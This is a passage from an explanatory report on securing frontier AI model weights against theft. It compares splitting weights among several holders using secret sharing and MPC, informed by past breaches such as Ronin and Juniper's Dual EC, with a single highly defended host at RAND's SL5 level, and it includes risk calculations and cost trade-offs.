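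Hackers later tricked a Sky Mavis employee and got into the company's network, where they gained control of its four validators. The old permission gave them a fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. The total was worth more than $500 million. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*.

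A thief needed control of five validators to steal from Ronin. Sky Mavis ran four, so breaking into two organisations was enough. After another organisation gave Sky Mavis temporary access to a fifth in November 2021, a thief had to break into only one. Before then, Ronin would have met a rule that no company may control enough keys to act alone. A model owner should therefore count how many separate organisations an attacker would have to break into, and count again whenever one holder gives another temporary access.

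### The Dual EC generator

Dual EC is a method for producing random numbers. The standards agency NIST adopted it in 2007 after the NSA promoted it, according to the trade magazine CIO. Companies that used it trusted NIST to choose a method whose output nobody could predict.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number that changes at every step. Multiplying Q by the secret number gives the output, and multiplying P by it gives the next secret number. If whoever chose the points picked a number e and made P equal to e times Q, they can multiply the output by e to get the next secret number and predict everything the generator produces from then on. The generator drops a few bits of each output, but an attacker can quickly try all the possible values of the missing bits.

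In 2007, cryptographers publicly warned that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could know a secret number, e, that would let them predict its output. In 2013, newspapers reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness in the standard. NIST withdrew the generator the following year. Nobody has published the NSA's value of e.

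Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations relied on for their VPNs. Juniper had chosen its own Q, which should have shut out anyone who knew the e for NIST's points. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2016) showed that the change let an attacker who only recorded VPN traffic decrypt it. Juniper had said that a second generator scrambled the output first, but a bug made the software skip that step. Juniper's engineers found the unauthorised code during an internal review, and the company announced it in December 2015.

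A flawed random number generator could expose a split model even if the holders never colluded, because anyone who could predict the dealer's masks could remove them from recorded messages. The holders would normally encrypt those messages in transit, but an attacker could still read them if the holders made their encryption keys with the same generator.

### What exposed them

The table lists Dual EC and Juniper separately, because different people may have exploited them.

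| Case | What people relied on | Who had control | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | A neutral supplier | CIA and BND, later the CIA alone | 48 years | Leaked CIA history | Covert ownership |
| StartCom | A separate company | WoSign | About 10 months | Browser makers' investigation | Covert ownership |
| VPN apps | Competing brands | Three hidden families | Unknown | Academic research | Covert ownership |
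| Multichain | Nodes no one person controlled | Its chief executive | Unknown | An arrest, then missing money | One administrator |
| Ronin | Nine keys, five needed | Hackers inside one company | Permission left open for 3 months | Missing money | One intruder |
| Dual EC | A neutral standard | Reportedly the NSA | About 6 years | Researchers' warnings, then a leak | State influence on a standard |
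| Juniper | The maker's own code | An unidentified intruder | About 3 years | Internal code review | One intruder |

Leaks or losses exposed four of the seven cases. Researchers had warned about Dual EC years before the leak, but companies went on using it. Routine outside audits exposed none of the seven, which is a bad sign for an owner that plans to rely on an annual audit of its holders.

### What the known cases leave out

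These cases are in the table because they failed and somebody found out, so we can't use them to estimate how often such arrangements fail. The cartel estimates mentioned earlier have a similar limitation. Signal's account-recovery system and Coinbase's shared wallets may have kept their parts separate for years, but nobody writes a post-mortem when that happens.

The record also overrepresents failures that are easy to discover. Suppose ten arrangements fail because thieves take money and ten because someone quietly copies a secret. If every theft becomes public but only one in ten cases of copying does, people will know of ten thefts and one case of copying. Pooling shares is a form of copying, so even a complete list of known cases would probably understate the danger to model weights.

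Only the VPN study started with a list of products and then looked for hidden links. It found them in at least 21 of the 100 most popular apps, and could have missed others. That rate is alarming, but it is weak evidence about large cloud companies, because it is easy to launch a free app under a second name and nobody could secretly set up a second company the size of Oracle.

### Which lessons apply to weight shares

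Some of the sums at stake were comparable to what a commercial thief could make from a model. The Ronin hackers took more than the $450 million in the earlier example, and Multichain lost less. Crypto AG is a better guide to what a state might do, since two governments kept up the deception for decades to get information they couldn't sell openly. But it gave them new messages every day, whereas a stolen model loses most of its value within a year or two. A state would have less reason to spend decades building a false holder for one model, though it could use the same company against each new one.

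The checks on control also work well for servers that hold model shares. An owner can trace a holder's parent companies, find out who can override its administrators, and delete permissions as soon as they are no longer needed. The owner can also generate masks with several unrelated methods and combine the results, so that an attacker would have to predict the output of every method.

A few of the attacks would achieve less against model weights. The permission at Ronin let the hackers obtain a signature, which was all they needed to move money. A similar permission at a holder might let an intruder query the model, but copying the weights would still require access to the share itself.

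The ways these cases were detected are much harder to apply to servers that hold model shares. Ronin's customers eventually noticed that their money was gone, but holders can pool copies of their shares while the originals stay in place and the model keeps working. Technical fingerprints like StartCom's serial numbers would also be less useful, because even independent holders have to run compatible MPC software and may produce similar traffic.

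Sky Mavis's main repair at Ronin was to add validators, with plans to go from nine to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. A model owner can't do the same, because a validator needs only an ordinary server and a key, whereas a model owner might find only three or four suitable holders.

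## Calculating the risk when servers are compromised together

An owner with only three or four suitable holders needs to know which of them could be compromised together. A threshold scheme doesn't account for this, because its protection depends only on how many holders an attacker controls. A 3-of-4 scheme protects the weights if an attacker controls any two holders, but not if the attacker controls any three.

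Suppose the holders are A, B, C and D. One government can give orders to A, B and C, and the servers of C and D run the same firmware. The assumption that any two of the four may be corrupt describes these holders poorly. It allows for A and D, or B and D, to be corrupt together, although nothing connects the holders in either pair. It also omits the ABC group, even though the government can collect all three shares and rebuild the model.

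Designers have long known that failures come in groups. In *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, Alpos and Cachin (2020) quote the Amazon executive Werner Vogels, who called independence between failing components an "absolutely unrealistic assumption". They study how servers agree on a shared record, and found that practical systems for doing this used only thresholds.

### Listing the sets that could fall together

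An adversary structure replaces the threshold with a list of the sets of holders that one party could corrupt together. If a set is on the list, so is every smaller set inside it, because a government that can command A, B and C can also command just A and B. The owner therefore needs to write down only the sets that are not contained in a larger set on the list, which here are {A, B, C} and {C, D}.

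A good list can allow for more corrupt servers than a threshold can. Alpos and Cachin describe 16 servers spread over four locations and four operating systems, with one server for each combination. Their system survives an attacker who takes over every server in one location and every server with one operating system, seven servers in all. With a threshold, a system of 16 servers could survive only five corrupt ones.

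Desmedt, Wang and Burmester use a simpler kind of list in *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions* (2005). They colour each computer by its platform and assume that an attacker can compromise all the computers of a few colours. If holders differed only in their platform, an owner could count colours instead of holders and use an ordinary threshold. But there may not be many colours, because few companies make secure hardware, as Dauterman and colleagues point out. Holders also share more than a platform. C has the same government as A and B but the same firmware as D, so no single colour describes it.

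### Fitting the shares to the list

*Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* (Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, 1993) shows that an owner can share a secret to fit any such list, as long as no set on it contains every holder. The owner makes random pieces that add up to the secret, one for each listed set that isn't contained in another. Each piece goes to every holder outside the set it was made for. Anyone who controls only the holders in a listed set therefore lacks at least one piece. A group that isn't contained in any listed set has at least one member outside each of them, so it has all the pieces.

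The example needs two pieces, so the owner can split the weight of 192 into 51,234 and 14,494, as before. The first piece, made for {A, B, C}, goes only to D. The second, made for {C, D}, goes to both A and B. The government gets only 14,494 and an attacker with the firmware flaw gets only 51,234, so neither learns anything about the weight.

C gets no piece because it is in both sets. Giving it one wouldn't help, since any group that includes C and isn't on the list also includes D and either A or B, and those two can rebuild the weight without C. The owner can save the cost of C's servers. B acts as a backup for A, but D has no backup and can stop the service by going offline.

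*Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) gives a method that often needs fewer pieces. The owner writes a formula for who may rebuild the secret, such as "D and (A or B)". At each "and", the owner splits the value into random parts that add up to it. At each "or", the owner gives the same value to both sides. This formula produces the same split as before.

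The two methods differ when, for example, A and B are bitter rivals, C and D are too, and any other pair might collude. The formula for this case is "(A and B) or (C and D)". Ito and colleagues' method makes four pieces and gives each holder two of them, which take up 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Benaloh and Leichter's method splits the weights twice, once for each pair of rivals, so each holder stores only 8 terabytes.

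No threshold scheme can do this, even one that gives some holders extra shares. A and B together must reach the threshold, so one of them has at least half the shares needed. The same is true of C and D. Those two holders could then reach the threshold together, and they are a pair that might collude.

### When the holders can compute

The holders also have to multiply secret numbers without revealing them, which is harder than storing them safely. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer worked out when this is possible without relying on the difficulty of some mathematical problem. As Cramer, Damgård and Maurer (2000), in *General Secure Multi-party Computation from any Linear Secret-Sharing Scheme*, state the result, holders can compute any function securely in these cases:

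- against passive (semi-honest) attackers, if and only if no two sets on the list cover all the holders
- against active (malicious) attackers, if and only if no three sets do.

The first condition is easiest to explain with Ito and colleagues' pieces. To multiply a weight by an input, someone has to multiply each piece of the weight by each piece of the input. If two sets don't cover everyone, some holder is outside both, so it has the pieces made for both and can multiply them. If no three sets cover everyone, at least one honest holder can calculate each product, so the others can't falsify it without that holder contradicting them.

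Thresholds are a special case. With a threshold of three, the first condition requires five holders, as in Shamir's method, and the second requires seven.

The four-holder example fails even the first condition, because {A, B, C} and {C, D} cover everyone. D has one piece of the weight and A and B have the other, so nobody can multiply a piece from one side by a piece from the other. Any two-holder scheme has the same limitation. In both cases, the holders can use cryptography that assumes some problem is hard to solve, or a trusted dealer can supply multiplication triples.

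The list must also include any dealer, because the dealer and either side can together recover the model. If the government could command the dealer as well as A, it wouldn't need D's piece. If the dealer's servers ran the same firmware as D's, one flaw would expose the whole model. The dealer must therefore be protected from both the government and flaws in D's firmware, which is another reason for the owner to act as the dealer.

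Alternatively, the owner could add a fifth holder, E, that has nothing in common with the others. The list becomes {A, B, C}, {C, D} and {E}, and no two of these sets cover everyone, so the holders can compute without a dealer. But E would have two of the three pieces and every other holder would have the third, so E could rebuild the model with any one of them.

### What complicated lists cost

The number of pieces can grow very quickly. With Ito and colleagues' method, each holder in an ordinary 3-of-5 scheme would store six pieces, or 48 terabytes, instead of the 8 terabytes that Shamir's method needs. With nine holders and a threshold of five, each would store 70 pieces, or 560 terabytes. Benaloh and Leichter put the worst case at around 2ⁿ pieces per holder for n holders. Cryptographers have since found better general methods, but the worst case for these methods still grows exponentially.

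Computing also takes more work. Desmedt and colleagues note that the work required by Hirt and Maurer's protocols depends on the length of the list, which generally grows exponentially with the number of holders. The work required by Cramer and colleagues' protocols depends instead on the size of the sharing scheme, which can be small even if the list is long. If the list meets the first condition, Cramer and colleagues can make any scheme based on linear equations suitable for multiplication by at most doubling its size.

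This overhead hardly matters for a frontier model, because a list for four holders has at most six largest sets. Software is a bigger obstacle, since most MPC programs for neural networks support only a few fixed arrangements. However, an owner could run the four-holder example on existing two-party software, because it is a two-party scheme in which one party has a backup.

### A formula for shared causes

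An adversary structure lists which sets of servers could be compromised together, but not how likely that is. It also treats the compromise of any unlisted set as impossible, although two unrelated thieves could still rob A and D in the same year.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face a similar problem, because a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable a pump and its backups together. Since the 1970s they have used a simple approximation called the beta-factor model. Suppose each holder has a probability p of being compromised in a given year, and a fraction b of that risk comes from causes that hit every holder at once. The chance that all n holders fall is then about

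bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a shared cause compromises every holder, and the second is the chance that every holder is compromised separately. If p is 10% and b is 20%, a shared cause occurs in 2% of years, and each holder has an 8% chance of being compromised on its own. With three holders, the total is 2% plus 0.05%, or 2.05%. If b were zero, the total would be 0.1%.

The table gives the yearly chance of losing every share when p is 10%. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured p either.

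| Holders | b = 0 | b = 5% | b = 20% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 2.64% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% | 2.00% | 5.00% |

Without shared causes, each extra holder makes the loss ten times less likely. If b is 20%, going from two holders to five only cuts the risk from 2.64% to 2.00%, and adding more can't bring it below 2%. Halving b to 10% reduces the risk much more, to 1.07% with three holders. With three holders, shared causes account for most of the risk once b exceeds about 1%.

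Refreshing the shares doesn't solve this problem because it helps only against separate break-ins, which account for only 0.05 of the 2.05 percentage points.

The formula assumes that a shared cause affects every holder or none, so it overstates the risk from a cause that only some of them share. Suppose two of three holders share a supplier and the third uses a different one. With the same p and b for the first two, the chance of losing all three shares is about 0.26%, roughly an eighth of the risk when all three use that supplier.

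### Adding probabilities to the list

An owner can combine the two methods by giving each set on its list a probability. In the four-holder example, suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that the government orders A, B and C to hand over their pieces, a 1% chance that someone exploits the firmware in C and D, and a 5% chance that any given holder is compromised for reasons specific to it. If these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

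| Who can rebuild the weights | Yearly chance of theft | Holders that can stop the service alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of the four | 2.14% | None |
| D with either A or B | 0.69% | D |
| A, B and D together | 0.13% | A, B and D |
| All four together | 0.12% | All |

Fitting the shares to the list cuts the risk by about two-thirds compared with the 3-of-4 scheme, even though rebuilding the weights takes only two holders instead of three. Requiring A, B and D together is safer still, because a thief who has D's piece then needs two more instead of one, but it lets any of the three stop the service. Also requiring C lowers the risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point and lets a fourth company shut the model down.

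### Where an estimate of b could come from

Power plants keep records of equipment failures, so engineers can count how many had a shared cause. For new designs, they can use a checklist like the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics. They score the system on factors such as physical separation and diversity of components, then convert the score into a value of b, usually between about 0.5% and 10%.

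Those values would probably be too low for model theft because thieves, unlike floods, are deliberate. A thief who gains nothing from a single share has a strong reason to look for a weakness that all the holders have in common.

An owner could try to estimate b by counting past break-ins at cloud companies and working out how many had a cause that affected several of them. Public records would push the estimate up, because incidents that affect hundreds of companies, like the theft of Drift's access tokens, are more likely to make the news than a quiet break-in at one company. They would also push it down, because most of the attackers in them weren't trying to rob a particular group of companies.

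Another approach is to map what the parties share and assume a probability for each item. *Representing Network Trust and Using It to Improve Anonymous Communication* (2014) did this for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through several relays. An adversary who watches both ends of a connection can work out who is talking to whom. The chance of an adversary doing so was over 10% with Tor's usual choice of relays. It fell to about 4.6% when users chose relays they had reason to trust, and to 1.7% when the service they were contacting also moved its server. The lowest possible figure was 1%, with independent risks at the two ends. These results show how much careful placement can help, but they rest on assumptions about the adversary rather than a count of real attacks.

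The most direct method would be to hire testers to attack all the holders. If they found 20 ways into A and five of them also worked at every other holder, b would be about 25%, provided a thief was equally likely to use any of the 20. Testers can't easily imitate a secret government order or a bribed contractor, so the owner would have to estimate those risks separately.

Nobody has measured b for companies that host AI models. No group of companies is known to be running a frontier model on shares, so there is no record of compromises to draw on. Even if such groups existed, the data would build up slowly. If p is 10% and b is 20%, a group of three holders suffers a shared compromise once every 50 years on average, so somebody who watched ten such groups for five years would expect one to occur, and might not notice it. The estimate could also go out of date before it was finished, since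 AI is changing how quickly attackers find shared flaws.

An owner therefore has to work with a range of risk estimates. With three holders and a p of 10%, a b of 5% gives a yearly risk of 0.59%, and a b of 50% gives 5.01%. No published data rule out either estimate.

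## Several share holders compared with one well-defended host

Whether it is worth splitting a model among three holders depends on what else the owner could do with the money. The main alternative is to keep the whole model in one facility, run by the owner or an outside host, and spend heavily on defending it.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND set out five levels of weight security, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

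| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

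Splitting a model among poorly defended holders doesn't move it far up this scale. If robbing one SL3 host costs slightly more than $1 million, robbing three that have nothing in common costs slightly more than $3 million. SL4 should stop attackers with $10 million, and SL5 should stop attackers with $1 billion.

### What a top-level facility requires

The most detailed plan for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

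Their design keeps the weights in a "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building that does all the work needing direct access to the weights, such as training and running the model. The enclave sits inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Enclaves at different sites can't connect to each other directly, so anything too large for an enclave's slow outgoing link has to travel on encrypted drives.

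Hardware limits how fast data can leave over the link, so that even a thief who has beaten every other defence can't get the weights out in a useful time. The draft lets each organisation choose the limit. At 100 kilobits per second, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about five years, or 116 days if the thief compressed it 16-fold. The same link could carry roughly 3,000 tokens of text per second, enough for many users.

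Holders running a model under MPC couldn't operate with such a low limit on link speed. Even if each of PUMA's three servers had its own link at that speed, they would need about 13 hours per token for a small model. Holders need fast links to each other, which a thief could also use.

The other requirements are just as strict:

- Only tested and signed software may run in the enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively.
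- The building follows American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio emissions, interlocking doors and no wireless devices.
- Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter unescorted, and two of them must always be present.
- Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights.
- Any link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

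Some of this isn't possible yet. The draft calls for AI chips that hide the weights from the rest of the server and resist physical tampering, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection. New security features take years to reach a chip, and the task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

An SL5 network also has no publicly accessible parts, so it couldn't run a chatbot for the public. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own and are worth more to the company used internally than sold.

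RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower facility that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts are sound. The software is fixed, outside connections are limited and few people may enter. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and believes they can be built now with proven technology.

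Comer and Young (2026) explain the preference for a custom design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, concluding that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". This also counts against splitting a model among several holders, since the likely holders are cloud companies with general-purpose data centres.

NIST's draft, which Guo and Tomlinson published in July, covers ordinary AI data centres and is much less demanding. It divides the computing environment into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It recommends "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program continually instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. It also recommends TEEs, human approval of critical actions and, for some high-security sites, limits on how fast data can enter and leave. It doesn't cover buildings, staff vetting or suppliers.

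Neither the SL5 draft nor the NIST draft recommends splitting weights across organisations, and RAND's summary of its design doesn't mention the idea. Guo and Tomlinson warn that linking several data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. But they are discussing training across several sites, and neither draft argues against secret sharing. The lack of a recommendation is weak evidence that security experts have considered secret sharing and rejected it.

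### Where defences stand in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said this was "well below" what they need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

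Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outsider can't see every defence or weakness, but it doesn't refute the main point. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that standard of protection, and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

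A blog post on that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and a ban on unapproved software. Anthropic blacked out the caveats on six of them. It also expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it blocks distillation and other ways of copying a model's abilities.

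IAPS gives a reason to doubt that companies will close the gap on their own. Some of the harm from a theft falls on national security and competitors rather than on the developer, so the developer is likely to spend too little on preventing one.

### Which attackers each arrangement stops

Splitting a model among several holders helps against criminals, but a well-defended single host may not need the help, because SL3 should already stop a gang with a million dollars. Real companies may fall short of SL3. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. Intruders who get into a company still have much more to do before they reach its weights. A gang that broke into one of three holders would get nothing usable, and most gangs would probably look for an easier target.

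Splitting the model among several holders has a smaller advantage against insiders. If a single host requires two people to approve any copying, a buyer has to corrupt two people, compared with six if three holders each have that rule. As in the earlier bribery example, that cuts the chance that nobody reports the offer from 64% to 26%. A single host could also require six approvals, which would be far cheaper than MPC, but its executives could change the rule or put pressure on all six people. No executive has that power over three separate companies. Anthropic's current standard leaves this problem open because a May 2025 amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard, which had previously excluded only those working for a state.

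Some insiders don't need the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Splitting the weights would not have stopped the contractors, because anyone with a valid key can still use a split model.

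SL5 is meant to stop hostile states, and a finished SL5 facility should do much better against them than three ordinary share holders would. But nobody is known to have built one for a frontier model, so today's choice is between one host at about SL3 and three such hosts. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of breaking into any one host, and its attempts are independent. Splitting the model among three hosts cuts its chance of stealing the model from 50% to 12.5%. If its chance against each host is 90%, it still succeeds 73% of the time. Sharing therefore helps most against a state that has difficulty breaking into each host.

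Sharing helps most clearly when the attacker is the host itself, since one share reveals nothing. With a single host, the usual remedy is to run the model inside a TEE. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes this approach for cases where the model's owner, the host and the user don't trust each other. But current TEEs don't protect against a host that attaches a recording device to its own servers. If chip makers deliver the tamper-resistant chips described in the SL5 draft, sharing will lose much of this advantage. The advantage also doesn't apply when the owner runs its own facility, since there is no outside host.

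The host's government can obtain the whole model with one order. Splitting the model among holders in three countries makes that much harder, at least if the companies don't do business in each other's countries. Spending more on one host's defence doesn't protect against such an order and may increase the government's access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies may need help from their own government's intelligence agencies to reach the top of SL4 and SL5. Thiergart and colleagues likewise doubt that private background checks are thorough enough, and point out that the best network encryption devices are available only to governments and their contractors. The best-defended host would therefore probably work closely with its government. An American developer might welcome that, but a French developer renting from an American host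 might not.

### The break-even

With three holders, a p of 10% and a b of 20%, the common-cause formula gives a yearly risk of about 2.05%. One host is the better choice only if its own yearly risk is lower than that.

| Risk from shared causes (b) | Yearly risk with three holders | How much safer than a typical holder one host must be |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59% | 17 times |
| 20% | 2.05% | 5 times |
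| 50% | 5.01% | 2 times |

The last column is roughly 1 divided by b, and it stays about the same if every holder's security improves. If p fell to 2% and b remained at 20%, three holders would have a risk of 0.4%, still a fifth of the risk with one holder. If an owner could defend each of three sites as well as a single site, sharing would always reduce the risk of theft from those sites. But the same budget has to cover three sites instead of one. Suppose it buys either one host with a 1% risk or three holders with a 10% risk each. Sharing is then safer only if b is below about 9%, which few groups of cloud companies could promise.

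Frontier developers use more than one host, though. Three clouds run complete copies of Claude, and a thief needs to rob only one of them. If each had a p of 10%, with a b of 20%, the chance of losing the model would be about 24% a year. Splitting the model among the same three companies would reduce the risk to 2.05%. Giving the whole model to just one of them would reduce it to 10% without any cryptography. That might be the easiest improvement available, although the owner would lose computing capacity and some sales.

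### The owner's own copies

Sharing protects the copies at the holders, but the owner still needs complete weights for training and research, and an attacker who steals those does not need to break into the holders. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common.

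Suppose the owner's site has a 3% yearly risk, independent of the others. The figures below assume that running the model for customers from that site does not increase that risk.

| Where the model runs | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| At the owner's site only | 3% |
| At the owner's site and three holders | 5.0% |
| At the owner's site and one outside host with a 10% risk | 12.7% |

Sharing is much safer than giving an ordinary outside host a full copy. It is less safe than using no outside companies, because it adds targets while the owner's own copy remains one. Serving customers from the owner's site also creates risk, since it opens the site to outside traffic. But an owner with enough computing capacity should consider sharing only if that extra risk would exceed about two percentage points.

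A developer also needs to protect the methods it uses to build its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends dividing knowledge of those methods among groups of staff so that few people know all of it. The developer keeps the methods however it stores its weights, so it needs a well-defended site of its own.

Three holders also require three buildings, three sets of administrators and fast links between the holders. Each extra administrator can reach only one share, so the risk of theft grows less than the number of administrators. But if the model needs all three shares to run, each added holder increases the risk of sabotage and breakdowns. If each holder is offline 1% of the time, the model is unavailable about 3% of the time, and one angry employee at any holder can stop it.

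### The best argument for each

The best argument for splitting a model among several holders is that SL5 doesn't exist yet. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably not reach it before AI systems automate AI research. Until then, an owner that needs outside capacity has to choose among imperfect hosts, and any host with the whole model can lose it through a single corrupt technician, court order or undiscovered flaw. If three companies each hold a share, a failure at only one of them exposes none of the model. Even if half of each holder's risk came from causes that affect all three, splitting the model would still halve the risk.

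The best argument for one host is that it could spend on security what several holders would spend on running MPC. If MPC makes a model 50 times slower, a service that normally costs $10 million a year to run would cost $500 million at each holder, or $1.5 billion for three. A single host could spend nearly all of that on guards, shielding and custom hardware. Its yearly security budget would then exceed the $1 billion that the most capable attacker RAND considers spends on an entire operation. Engineers also know how to build these defenses, whereas nobody has shown that MPC works on a model of frontier size.

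For an American developer worried mainly about thieves and foreign states, the case for one well-defended host is much stronger than the case for sharing. Sharing makes more sense for a developer that must use outside hosts, distrusts them or their governments, and can tolerate slow service.

### Mixed designs

An owner can get some of the benefits of sharing without running the model under MPC. The cheapest way is to encrypt a stored copy and split only the key, for example among three organisations, any two of which can restore it. A 32-byte key costs almost nothing to store, and splitting it needs no special chips. Someone who steals the encrypted copy also needs two pieces of the key to read it. This method suits old models, emergency backups and the encrypted drives that carry weights between SL5 sites. It doesn't protect a running model, even if the key holders must approve each restart,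 because a host that has decrypted the weights once can keep a copy.

Splitting control among teams at one site is close to what developers already do. Anthropic adopted two-party authorisation in 2025, and the SL5 draft suggests enforcing this with split keys, so that neither person can act alone even by tampering with the approval software. At least one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group. An owner could also put them in different departments with different managers. Splitting control this way protects well against one dishonest employee at little cost, but it does not protect against the company's leadership or a government that can give the company orders.

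Since MPC could realistically support only a small service, the owner could also reserve it for its most sensitive model, but that model is often the one that needs the most computing. A model that does AI research has to run at large scale, and researchers need direct access to its weights to retrain and study it. Such a model belongs in something like a weight enclave.

A finished, specialised model with few users would be a better candidate, such as one that several governments use to find flaws in their own software. RAND's design would run the model faster and probably protect it better from theft, but it would keep the model in a single building, and the other governments would have to trust the government of the country where that building stood. If they couldn't agree on where to put it, they could each hold a share and accept slower answers.
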